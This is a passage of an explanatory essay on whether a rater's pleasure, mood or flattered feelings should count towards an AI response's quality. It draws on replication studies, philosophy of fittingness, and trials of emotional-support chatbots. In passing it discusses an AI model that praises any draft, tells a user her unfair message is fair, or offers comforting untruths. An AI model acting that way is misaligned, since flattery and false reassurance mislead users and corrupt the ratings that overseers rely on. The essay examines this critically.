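The interviewer made 84 calls across two kinds of weather and three ways of starting the conversation, so each condition had about 14 students. Given how much the students' answers varied, a difference between two conditions had to reach about 1.3 points to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore detect only a very large effect, and the size of the 1.71-point gap it found is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3 points.

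Other early studies had the same weakness. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that early studies of mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per condition and typically found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. He argues that these effects are implausibly large, because a sad film can lower life satisfaction only by first lowering mood, and so should affect life satisfaction less than it affects mood. If the film lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, then life satisfaction should fall by 0.3 standard deviations. Yet the early studies found effects on life satisfaction at least as large as the effects such methods usually have on mood.

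*The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap, Anusic and Wortman, 2017) reported nine new tests, each with 118 to 401 participants. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. According to Lucas, who worked on these replications, the nine studies together give an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average.

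The non-significant results could mean that mood has a small effect or none. If the true effect were 0.15 standard deviations, an experiment with 100 happy and 100 sad people would find a significant difference less than one time in five, so most of the nine tests would probably have missed it. Researchers would need about 1,400 people to find it four times out of five. The results fit much less well with an effect of one standard deviation, which nearly any of the tests should have detected.

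The weather result has fared even worse. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched 96,472 answers from a yearly Australian survey to weather records. The survey interviewed the same people each year, so they could compare each person's answers in different weather. Sunshine had a statistically significant effect, but one standard deviation more of it raised reported life satisfaction by only 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At that rate, going from the darkest day in their data to the brightest would add about 0.07 points. Rain had no significant effect. Having another adult in the room during the interview added about 0.04 points, more than a standard deviation of sunshine did.

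Other large studies mostly agree that the effect is tiny. Lucas and Lawless found no evidence that weather systematically affected life satisfaction among almost a million Americans. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found an effect that was significant but small compared with the effects of social and economic circumstances. But a German study by Kämpfer and Mutz, cited in the 2025 review *How weather conditions affect well-being*, found higher life satisfaction on sunny days.

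The 1983 experiment may have found a larger effect because its researchers chose the days so carefully. Simonsohn (2015) considers this and two other explanations in *Rain & Happiness*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. But he points out that the unusual ratings came from the rainy days, which followed other rainy days, not from the first sunshine of spring. Lucas and Lawless also found no larger effect on days when the weather was unusual for the season.

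Both groups could already have put their mood down to something else, the Australians because they had answered many other questions first and the Illinois students because they had been awake for hours before the telephone rang. The Australian answers also varied slightly less than the students' answers, so greater variation did not hide an effect. Simonsohn adds that the original gap of 1.7 points is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who lost their husband or wife.

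### What the failed replications leave standing

Simonsohn does not conclude that the theory is wrong. Schwarz had told him that the 1983 study was about people misreading their mood, not about the weather, and that the survey studies never measured mood. The objection is fair, because if sunshine barely changes how people feel, a survey that finds no effect of sunshine is weak evidence of what a real change of mood would do. But it doesn't apply to experiments that change mood directly, or to Eid and Diener (2004), who measured both mood and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months. They found that mood varied considerably while life satisfaction did not, and that short-term changes in life satisfaction were only weakly related to mood.

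Some of the evidence that Schwarz used to extend the theory has also failed to replicate. He includes facial expressions among the bodily signals that people use as information, and cites an experiment by Strack, Martin and Stepper (1988). They found that cartoons seemed funnier to people who held a pen in their teeth, which produces something like a smile. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* and found no evidence that secretly getting people to smile or frown affects how they feel, according to PsyPost's *Effect of facial expression on emotional state not replicated in multilab study* (2016). This is a problem for the claim about faces, but people could still misread a mood they really have.

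Lucas thinks that people probably do use their mood as the theory describes, but that this is one process among several and usually a weak one. Most people know a great deal about their own lives, such as whether they are ill or have work, and don't need to rely on how they feel today to judge them. Small changes in a questionnaire can still matter in large samples. Deaton (2012) found that asking Americans about politics first caused a moderate drop in life satisfaction, which disappeared when another question turned their attention back to their own lives. Nobody has established whether mood caused the drop.

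Feddersen and colleagues argue that mood matters most when a question is hard to answer. Weather affected their respondents' overall life satisfaction, but had almost no significant effect on their satisfaction with nine specific things, including their job, health and home. The effect on overall satisfaction also declined as people answered the same question in successive years. Both results fit the theory, since someone with a ready answer has less need to consult a feeling. But the effect is so small that it could easily miss significance on some questions by chance. Buscha, in *Does Daily Sunshine make you Happy?*, found a link between sunshine and job satisfaction in British data, although he too describes the effects of weather as very small in general.

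### Rating jobs and teachers

Few raters are asked how satisfied they are with life. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, Askim and Knardahl (2021) used questions closer to those in an ordinary workplace survey. They used pictures and film music to put 67 Norwegian employees into a good, a neutral and a bad mood in turn. In each mood, the employees answered questions about their work, health and personality, with one of the pictures still on the screen. Mood had some influence on the answers to only four of the 20 questions analysed. These four concerned having too much work, support from colleagues, satisfaction with opportunities for personal development, and agreeableness. With 20 questions, one significant result could easily occur by chance, so the evidence for any particular question is weak.

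An experiment on teaching found a much larger effect. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten of the groups had 500 grams of chocolate cookies to share. The same teachers taught the same content to all the groups. Afterwards, 112 students completed a 38-question evaluation. The groups with cookies gave the teachers an average of 113.4 points and the other groups gave them 109.2, an effect size of 0.68. The groups with cookies also gave higher scores to the course overall (effect size 0.51) and to the course material (0.66), which was identical for every group.

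The scores rose by 4.2 points in about 110, or 4%. The effect size was 0.68 because the students mostly gave similar scores, so the rise was large compared with the differences between them. Such a rise could matter a good deal to a faculty that ranks its teachers by these scores, because the teachers' averages may be close together too.

The result is less certain than it looks, because students in the same group shared a session. If one group had a lively discussion or an irritating member, all of its scores might rise or fall together, and its five or six forms would carry less information than forms from five or six unrelated students. The p-values in Hessler and colleagues' paper almost exactly match those calculated by treating all 112 students as unrelated, with half in each condition. This suggests that their analysis did not account for the groups.

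How much this matters depends on how similar the scores within each group were. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. The table shows p-values recalculated for two possible values of this correlation, assuming groups of equal size.

| Intraclass correlation | p-value, teachers | p-value, course overall |
|---|---|---|
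| 0, as reported | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The difference in the teachers' scores would probably remain in a proper analysis, but the difference for the course overall might not. Either way, the size of the effect is uncertain. Even without allowing for groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 runs from about 0.3 to 1.05.

It is also unclear whether the cookies worked by improving the students' mood. *The gift of food and the utility of student feedback* (Bartlett, 2018), a commentary on the experiment, treats the cookies as a gift. Grateful students may have wanted to give something in return, as Rogers and colleagues suggest people do after a compliment. The cookies may also have improved the session. Students who are no longer hungry can concentrate better, people who share food may talk to each other more, and teachers may enjoy teaching a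 cheerful group. In that case, some of the extra points would be accurate, because the students with cookies had a better class. A better class can't justify their higher opinion of the material, although they might have found it easier to follow when they weren't hungry.

An earlier experiment with chocolate rules out some of these explanations. Youmans and Jee (2007), in *Fudging the Numbers*, arranged for an independent experimenter to collect course evaluations in six discussion sections. The experimenter offered chocolate to three sections just before they filled in the forms, and these students gave more favourable evaluations. The teaching was already over, so the chocolate could not have improved it. The students also had less reason to feel grateful to the teacher, since the chocolate came from somebody else. That makes mood a more likely explanation here than in the experiment with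 cookies. But with only three sections in each group, one unusually good or bad section could have produced much of the difference.

### What size of effect to expect

For a broad judgment such as life satisfaction, the best estimate is that people in a good mood give ratings about 0.15 standard deviations higher than people in a bad mood. If the effect were the same at the firm whose five-point ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, a review would be 0.12 points higher when the manager was in a good mood than when the manager was in a bad one. That is less than the 0.17 points associated with one standard deviation of ingratiation. The estimate comes mostly from experiments that tried to change people's moods, and a manager's mood may vary less between ordinary workdays.

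The effect is probably smaller when a question is specific and the rater knows the answer, such as whether a report arrived on time. It may be larger when the question is vague and the rater has little else to go on, as when a student who can't judge a lecturer's expertise has to rate the teaching "overall". The experiments with cookies and chocolate are consistent with this, but they can't establish how much larger the effect is, because they compared few groups and a treat may affect ratings through more than mood. An effect of 0.68 on teaching scores is possible, but a repetition with many more groups would probably find a smaller one.

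Even a small effect can matter if many raters share the same mood. Askim and Knardahl point out that moods mostly add random error when some people are in a good mood and others are in a bad one. If half the raters were happy and half were sad, a gap of 0.15 standard deviations would account for less than 1% of the variation in their scores, and the average would hardly change. But rumours of job losses can lower the mood of a whole department, and a long shift might do the same to a team of paid annotators. The average then moves by the full effect of the mood. If one class of 100 students were happy and another sad, the gap between their averages would be about as large as the difference that chance typically produces between classes of that size. Adding more students would shrink the chance difference but not the effect of mood.

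## Tests for when a rater's pleasure counts towards quality

Experiments can show how much a compliment or a cookie raises the average score. To decide whether a particular rater's pleasure should count, we also need to know who is fit to judge the response and what state they should be in when they judge it. Philosophers have described such judges in very different ways.

### Who is fit to judge

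In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argued that some people are in a better state than others to respond to a poem, even if beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it. Without that difference, every reader's feeling would seem as right as any other's, but nobody takes seriously a reader who thinks John Ogilby, a minor poet, the equal of Milton. A critic can be in no condition to judge a poem, just as a man with a fever doesn't trust his palate to judge flavours.

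Hume's ideal critics have good sense, delicate feelings, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. He held that their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He used "delicacy" to mean responding to every ingredient of a work, however small, and illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both think it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

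Hume also wanted critics to be calm and to set aside any friendship or enmity with the author. He told them to read a work more than once, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought", and showy writing can please at first but soon lose its appeal.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth (1951) imagined a much less human judge, this time of moral questions. On his theory, an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows all non-moral facts, perceives everything, has no personal interests at stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal.

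Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, reprinted from a 1989 symposium, defined a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right circumstances, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. Lewis then had to explain, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. His theory ties value to our attitudes without making our opinions about value automatically true. A developer who wants a model to write comforting replies has to answer similar questions, such as whether the rater must be upset and whether it matters if the reply comforts anyone else.

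Johnston wrote about response-dependence but, according to Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, later argued that few of our concepts refer to dispositions to produce responses in us. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but it is unclear how that could be a causal explanation if being red is just a disposition to look red. Similarly, "The reply comforted her because it was comforting" explains very little. A real explanation would name what in the reply comforted her, such as its acknowledgment that her brother's silence hurts.

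### The demon and the saucer of mud

Many philosophers hold that something is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. An admirable person, for example, is someone it is fitting to admire. On the same view, a joke is funny only if it merits amusement, so causing amusement is not enough (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Rational Sentimentalism* by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson).

A good reason to have an attitude doesn't always make the attitude fitting. Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on us unless we prefer a saucer of mud. In Hooker's *Fittingness and Well-Being* (2024), the demon will torture us unless we admire him. The threat gives us a good reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him any more admirable. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) calls this the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem.

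D'Arms and Jacobson made a similar point in 2000 with a rich, touchy friend who will become less generous if he suspects you envy him. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable. They also described the moralistic fallacy, concluding that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. For example, a cruel joke can be funny even if people ought not to laugh.

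Raters can make a related mistake when they conclude that a response is good because the feeling it gives them is good to have. If Reply A helps the woman sleep, she has a reason to be glad of her pleasure, but the accusation in her draft is still false. Her better sleep is the wrong kind of reason to rate the reply highly as advice, though it would count in the reply's favour if she had asked only for comfort.

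Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude, such as a person's courage, from reasons that come from the attitude itself, such as the fact that admiring a demon would stop him from torturing you. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that this distinction solves the problem of telling the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. They are more attracted to the idea that a reason of the right kind must justify the attitude and also be what one favours the object for. You can admire a woman for her courage, but you can hardly admire the demon for his threat. This idea also seems to fail in special cases, and they end unsure whether the problem has a solution.

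### Four tests

These theories suggest four questions about a rater's pleasure:

1. Cause: did the response cause the feeling? (A man with a fever may be tasting his illness.)
2. Relevance: did features relevant to the request cause it? (The demon's threat has no bearing on whether he is admirable.)
3. Disclosure: would the rater keep the score on learning the cause? (Showy writing may please only until the reader looks again.)
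4. Truth: is the feeling free of false beliefs? (Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts.)

If the woman feels better because a friend called, her pleasure fails the cause test, whichever request she made. Sometimes only part of her pleasure fails. Suppose her mood was 3 out of 10 before she read the reply and 6 afterwards, and the call alone would have raised it to 5. The reply then accounts for only one of the three points. It might have comforted her just as well without the call, so the small share doesn't count against it.

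A compliment on a rater's prose passes the cause test, but it fails the relevance test if she asked whether to send the message. "Relevant" must mean that a feature bears on what she asked for. If it meant that the feature makes the reply good, we would need to know how good the reply was before applying the test.

Reply A's verdict only partly passes the relevance test. Her pleasure at hearing that she was right to refuse the loan has little to do with whether she should send the message. Her pleasure at hearing that the message is fair is relevant to that question, even though the message is unfair.

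When the rater wants comfort, it is harder to say which features of a reply are irrelevant to its quality. If a silly misprint makes her laugh and feel better, the reply seems to deserve no credit for the accident. But Hume, discussing the supposed faults of the poet Ariosto, held that if they please people they can't be faults, however unexpected the pleasure. By the same reasoning, if misprints reliably comforted distressed people, we would have to count them as a merit in comforting replies.

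For the disclosure test, suppose the woman learns that her brother described the quarrel to the same model and that it told him he was right too. She would probably lower her score for Reply A but would have less reason to lower Reply B's, because she can check its correction against her own memory.

Some people enjoy flattery even when they recognize it. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, quote George Bernard Shaw: "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." A rater who enjoys being thought worth flattering would keep the score she gave even after learning exactly what caused it, but the score would still be no evidence that her plan was sound.

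The disclosure test can also reject pleasure that should count. Explaining a joke usually stops people laughing, even if the joke was funny. A man who learns that counsellors routinely use the phrase that comforted him may feel foolish and withdraw an accurate score. People also discount their moods for mistaken reasons, and flattery can keep some of its effect after they recognize it. How a rater would react to learning the cause of their pleasure is therefore some evidence of whether it should count, but not proof.

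The woman's pleasure at Reply A's verdict on her draft fails the truth test, because it depends on her believing that the message is fair. A kind untruth is a harder case. Suppose she has asked only for comfort, and a third reply tells her that her brother is silent because he is ashamed of himself, when in fact he is still furious. She believes the reply and sleeps well. The reply did comfort her, and denying this because it was untrue would be close to the moralistic fallacy. The untruth is a separate fault, which may outweigh the comfort if she acts on what she was told.

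A feeling can also be irrelevant even when it involves no false beliefs. If the woman really does write beautifully and knows that the compliment is flattery, her pleasure may involve no mistake.

### What is wrong with flattery

Eylon and Heyd argue that flattery is a counterfeit compliment even when it is true. They contrast it with gold coins, which keep their value when offered as a bribe. A compliment loses its value as a compliment when somebody uses it to win favour, because the flatterer might just as well have offered a false one. The recipient learns nothing from it, just as the manager learns nothing from an employee who would have praised any reorganization.

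A flatterer usually deceives, since flattery normally works only if its target takes it for an honest compliment. Flattery can also be unfair to others, as when the flatterer gets a promotion somebody else deserved. But Eylon and Heyd think moral theories concerned only with deception and harm miss what is distinctive about flattery. They follow Plato, who put it in the same class as pastry cooking that passes for medicine, because both aim at pleasure and ignore what is good for the person. A manager who wants the respect of somebody competent to judge her work gets only a pleasant imitation of it from a flatterer.

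Eylon and Heyd blame people who let themselves believe praise they could have seen through. But they call susceptibility to flattery "the vice of a virtue", because honest compliments and other people's opinions rightly matter to us. Someone who didn't care what anyone thought would be safe from flatterers, but Eylon and Heyd regard such indifference as a moral defect too.

Whether flattery is wrong and whether it distorts a score are separate questions. An employee who sincerely admires his manager's reorganization does nothing wrong by telling her so, but his praise may still raise his scores for unrelated work. If she later decided that he was flattering her and marked down his reports, she would be making another error, because his motives don't affect whether his figures are right.

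If an AI model would have praised any draft, its praise gives no information about a particular user's draft, even if the model wants nothing from the user. Eylon and Heyd say a flatterer aims to win favour, so praise from a model that wants nothing might not be flattery in the full sense. But they add that flatterers who are unaware of their own reasons are similarly unreliable.

### Which tests are necessary, and whether any are sufficient

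Pleasure counts towards quality only if it passes the cause and relevance tests, whatever the rater asked for. If she asked for advice, it also has to pass the truth test, because pleasure that depends on an error is no good reason to think the advice is right. It doesn't have to pass the disclosure test for either comfort or advice, but a rater who would change her score if she learned what caused her pleasure has a reason to apply the other tests more carefully.

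| What pleased the woman | Her request | Cause | Relevance | Disclosure | Truth | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's call | Either | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Passes | No |
| Praise of her prose that she knows is flattery but enjoys | Advice | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | No |
| The claim that her draft is fair | Advice | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Fails | No |
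| The correction to her draft | Advice | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes, as evidence |
| Acknowledgment of her hurt | Comfort | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes, as part of the quality |
| A kind untruth about her brother | Comfort | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Fails | Yes, but the untruth is a separate fault |

For advice, passing all four tests is not sufficient. A patient's relief at hearing that his pain is nothing serious can pass all four if the diagnosis is correct, but he would have been just as relieved if the diagnosis had been wrong.

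The patient can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The woman can tell whether the correction in Reply B is right, because she knows who told their mother about the quarrel. But she may be no better than the patient at judging whether a corrected message would end the quarrel.

Under normal conditions, a rater's relief that passes the cause and relevance tests is enough to show that the reply did some good as comfort. It doesn't show that the reply would comfort anyone else, or that the rater's score is right, since a mildly soothing reply doesn't merit 10 out of 10 just because it soothed her in the right way.

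### A judge without feelings

Firth's observer seems a poor judge of comfort or comedy. If "dispassionate" means having no feelings, the observer could know that a joke makes other people laugh but would never find it funny. The observer could only report other people's responses, much as a paid rater guesses how a distressed person would take a reply. If "dispassionate" excludes only things like grudges and favouritism, the observer might laugh at the joke but would still not be in distress.

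Firth was writing about moral judgment, where it seems more natural to require a dispassionate judge. Some philosophers reject that requirement even there. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human reach.

Hume's critics have feelings, but his requirement of "perfect serenity" would disqualify the woman on the night she feels awful. That requirement suits someone judging a poem, but his remarks on oratory are more useful for judging comfort. An orator speaks to a particular audience, so a critic from another age or country has to imagine being in that audience's situation. A calm rater could likewise try to imagine being hurt by a brother's silence, though the rater may imagine it badly.

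Normal conditions therefore have to vary with the task, and perhaps with the person. Hume thought that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Pál-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, argues more generally that whether an emotion is fitting depends on what the person cares about and is committed to. One sister might take comfort from a reminder of her brother's past kindness and another might find it painful, without either misjudging it.

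Firth's theory leaves less room for such differences. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) classes it as absolute and dispositional, and argues that it can therefore explain genuine moral disagreement. If two people disagree about whether a lie was wrong, they disagree about how the same ideal observer would react. The two sisters don't disagree in this way, because each can accept that the reminder comforts one of them and hurts the other.

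### Choosing the conditions without a circle

Yates pointed out that normal conditions can't be defined simply as those that lead to the right verdict, because then approval could never be what makes a reply good. Firth avoided a similar circle by limiting the observer's omniscience to non-moral facts. If the observer already knew which acts were right, the theory would explain rightness in terms of itself.

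Hume needed a way to recognize good critics that didn't depend on their liking good poems. He argued that whether somebody has good sense and is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can debate like any other. Finding the key in the barrel was a check of this sort. It proved that the tasters could detect leather and iron, but not that those flavours spoil a wine.

Hume also thought that every work has a purpose, and we can use this idea to choose the conditions. He said that eloquence aims to persuade, history to instruct, and poetry to please. A comforting reply aims to ease somebody's distress, so the rater should be distressed about the matter in question, should have read the whole reply, and should not have just had good news.

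Advice about the message should help the woman deal well with her brother. Someone judging that advice should know who told the siblings' mother, be calm enough to think about the consequences, and have nothing to gain from a particular verdict. We can write down both sets of conditions before we see any reply, so they don't depend on which reply is better.

Someone still has to decide what the purpose is. A woman who writes that she feels awful may want to feel better by any means, or she may want only comfort she won't regret in the morning. Choosing between these requires a value judgment, but the judgment is about her request and doesn't presuppose that either reply is better. The rater's task is also easier than Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's, because they were examining a general definition of value and the rater only has to judge a response to one request.

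Pettit describes another way to identify distorting influences. People who want "red" to refer to the same property discount some of the appearances on which they differ, and they treat the conditions that best help them agree as favourable. The same method should work fairly well for personal compliments. If an employee flatters his manager but not his colleagues, the manager and colleagues may disagree about his work, and discounting the effect of the compliments should bring their scores closer together.

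Comparing raters' scores would work badly for influences that affect everyone alike. If all raters give long answers too much credit, they already agree, so we would see no reason in their scores to discount length. We would have to reread the request and judge whether the extra paragraphs helped the person who made it.

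## Emotional support: feeling better as part of the result

Suppose a woman writes only that she feels awful tonight, and a counsellor calls the reply good support. The counsellor may be right that it would comfort most people. But if she feels as bad as she did before, the reply didn't give her the comfort she was asking for.

She also knows things the counsellor can't see on the page, such as whether three friends have already told her the same thing today. She may misread the rating scale, but she probably knows whether she feels better.

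Research on psychotherapy gives some support for trusting recipients over observers. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of their therapist's empathy predicted therapy's success better than ratings by therapists or observers did. But patients often report their own symptoms too, so someone who answers every question generously will seem to have had both an empathetic therapist and a good recovery.

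A rater who is upset about her brother is the authority on how she feels now. But she can only predict how distressed she will be next month, and she may not notice if she is coming to depend on whoever comforts her. She could sleep well tonight, yet in a month still be miserable and unable to get to sleep without an hour's chat. Her top score for tonight's reply would still have been accurate about how she felt when she gave it.

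### Scoring a conversation by the distress it relieves

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced ESConv, a dataset for training and testing systems that offer emotional support. They trained crowdworkers as supporters and paired them with other crowdworkers who had a problem to discuss, such as a breakup or a lost job. To measure comfort, they asked the help-seekers to rate the intensity of their distress from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. During the conversation, the help-seekers also gave up to five stars for helpfulness after every two messages from the supporter.

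Average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14, and about 80% of the helpfulness ratings were four or five stars. But the fall is weak evidence of how well such conversations usually work, because the researchers used it to decide which conversations to keep. They collected 2,472 and dropped those that were very short or that the help-seeker had abandoned. They then applied several criteria to the remaining 1,342, including a fall in distress of at least one point, and kept 1,053. They also had no comparison group of people who spent the same 23 minutes doing something else, and about a quarter of the help-seekers were describing a past problem.

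The researchers sometimes changed the help-seekers' distress ratings. In 130 conversations, rated distress had fallen by less than a point although the other criteria were met. Liu and colleagues concluded that most of these help-seekers had read the scale backwards, taking 5 to mean that they felt good. The researchers used the help-seekers' written comments and star ratings to revise the distress ratings in 92% of these cases, and kept the conversations.

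Researchers can correct a misread scale without overriding the recipient's authority on her own distress, since that authority doesn't extend to what they meant by 5. However, a help-seeker who liked her supporter but felt no better would leave much the same record, with a high star rating and no fall in distress. Unless her comments made this clear, the correction would erase a real case of satisfaction without relief.

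ESConv became a standard resource, and *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of support systems, surveys the publications that use it. Some later projects use a language model to estimate how a distressed person feels instead of asking them. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025), a model predicts how distressed the help-seeker would be after the conversation. The researchers chose the model whose predictions best matched real help-seekers' ratings in ESConv. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), a model reads a conversation with a simulated patient and judges whether the patient feels worse, the same or better, or has had the problem solved. Such scores are easy to produce, but they are observers' guesses, and when the patient is simulated, they can't be checked against a real person's answer.

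### Ratings of the therapist and later symptoms

Psychotherapy researchers have long compared patients' views of the therapeutic relationship with changes in their symptoms. They usually measure the working alliance, which covers the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals and methods of treatment. *Psychotherapy Works* reports a meta-analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 treatments, that found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome at the end of therapy. Most of the studies measured alliance once, during treatment.

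A correlation of 0.28 leaves about 92% of the variation in outcomes unexplained. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 out of 100 patients with an above-average alliance will also have an above-average outcome, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A clinic could use alliance scores to spot treatments that may need attention, but not as a substitute for measuring symptoms.

Some of the correlation could arise because patients who are already recovering think better of their therapist. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, a systematic review, describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that addressed this. Patients who rated the alliance more highly after three weeks with an online programme improved more, even after the researchers allowed for early changes in symptoms. The review also covers a study by Berger and colleagues,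 in which patients' ratings at 12 weeks predicted changes in depression both in ordinary therapy and in therapy that added technology. Therapists' ratings at 12 weeks were related to outcome only when technology was added.

Users also report an alliance with chatbots, sometimes within days. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 anxious or depressed users of the Wysa app within five days of their installing it. The average alliance score was 3.64 out of 5, and it was higher three days later among the 226 who answered again. People who disliked the app had probably stopped using it by then, and one author worked for the company that makes it. A high score in the first five days also means something slightly different from a high score midway through a long treatment, when a patient has had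 time to find out whether the methods help.

### Feeling heard when the listener is a machine

People often want to feel heard more than they want their problem solved. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people responses written by a human or an AI and varied the source labels. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants generally found the AI's responses more supportive, but they felt more heard when they believed a human had written to them. When all the labels were accurate, human and AI responses made people feel equally heard. The AI's better wording seems to have roughly offset the effect of knowing that an AI wrote the response.

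*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which an AI wrote every response and the researchers assigned author labels at random. Participants rated the responses as more empathetic when they were labelled "human", but less so the more they suspected the human had used AI to edit them.

Feeling heard often includes a belief that somebody took the trouble to listen, and that belief is false if nobody did. The recipient may therefore have a reason to respond differently to the same words, though an observer might call this a bias. Her rating can show whether she felt heard, but not whether anyone heard her.

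Ratings of emotional support also depend on whether people get the listener they wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which short empathetic replies from AI scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those from humans, so a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. In most of that research, people could not choose the source and did not know whether it was a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. In the combined results from 944 people, those who preferred AI rated its support higher than a human's, while those who preferred a human did not.

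An observer reading the transcripts could judge how well each supporter wrote, but would not know which participants had hoped to talk to a person. This is a strong reason to ask the recipient instead.

### Trials that waited to see what happened

If feeling better after a conversation reliably led to being better off, the two would rise together in studies that measured both. The most informative comparison is in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of one AI model by altering its internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British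 adults to a version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
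| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People liked the friendlier versions more, felt slightly better after talking to them and missed them more, but their health was no different. The trial was large enough to detect even a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

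First-day ratings also poorly predicted what the same people would think later. The friendlier versions began with an 11-point lead for engagement that shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over time, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from their AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. This is worrying, but missing something after a month of daily use falls well short of addiction, and the trial found no damage to health from the friendlier versions.

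The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics with the AI. Personal conversations were more likeable at first, but people who had them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

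*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with first-year students at the University of British Columbia, many of whom are lonely after leaving home. For two weeks, 296 students texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners and left students in a less negative mood than journaling did. But The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* reports that loneliness fell by 9% with a human partner and by only 2% with either the bot or the journal.

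A reader scoring those messages for empathy would therefore have preferred the supporter that did less to reduce loneliness. Li thinks the bot's users received support but missed the chance to give it. The result may not apply to people who are housebound or have few others to talk to, and it doesn't show that the bot did harm.

The trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly on average, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change. People assigned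 to personal conversations ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, or about 4% of a standard deviation. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

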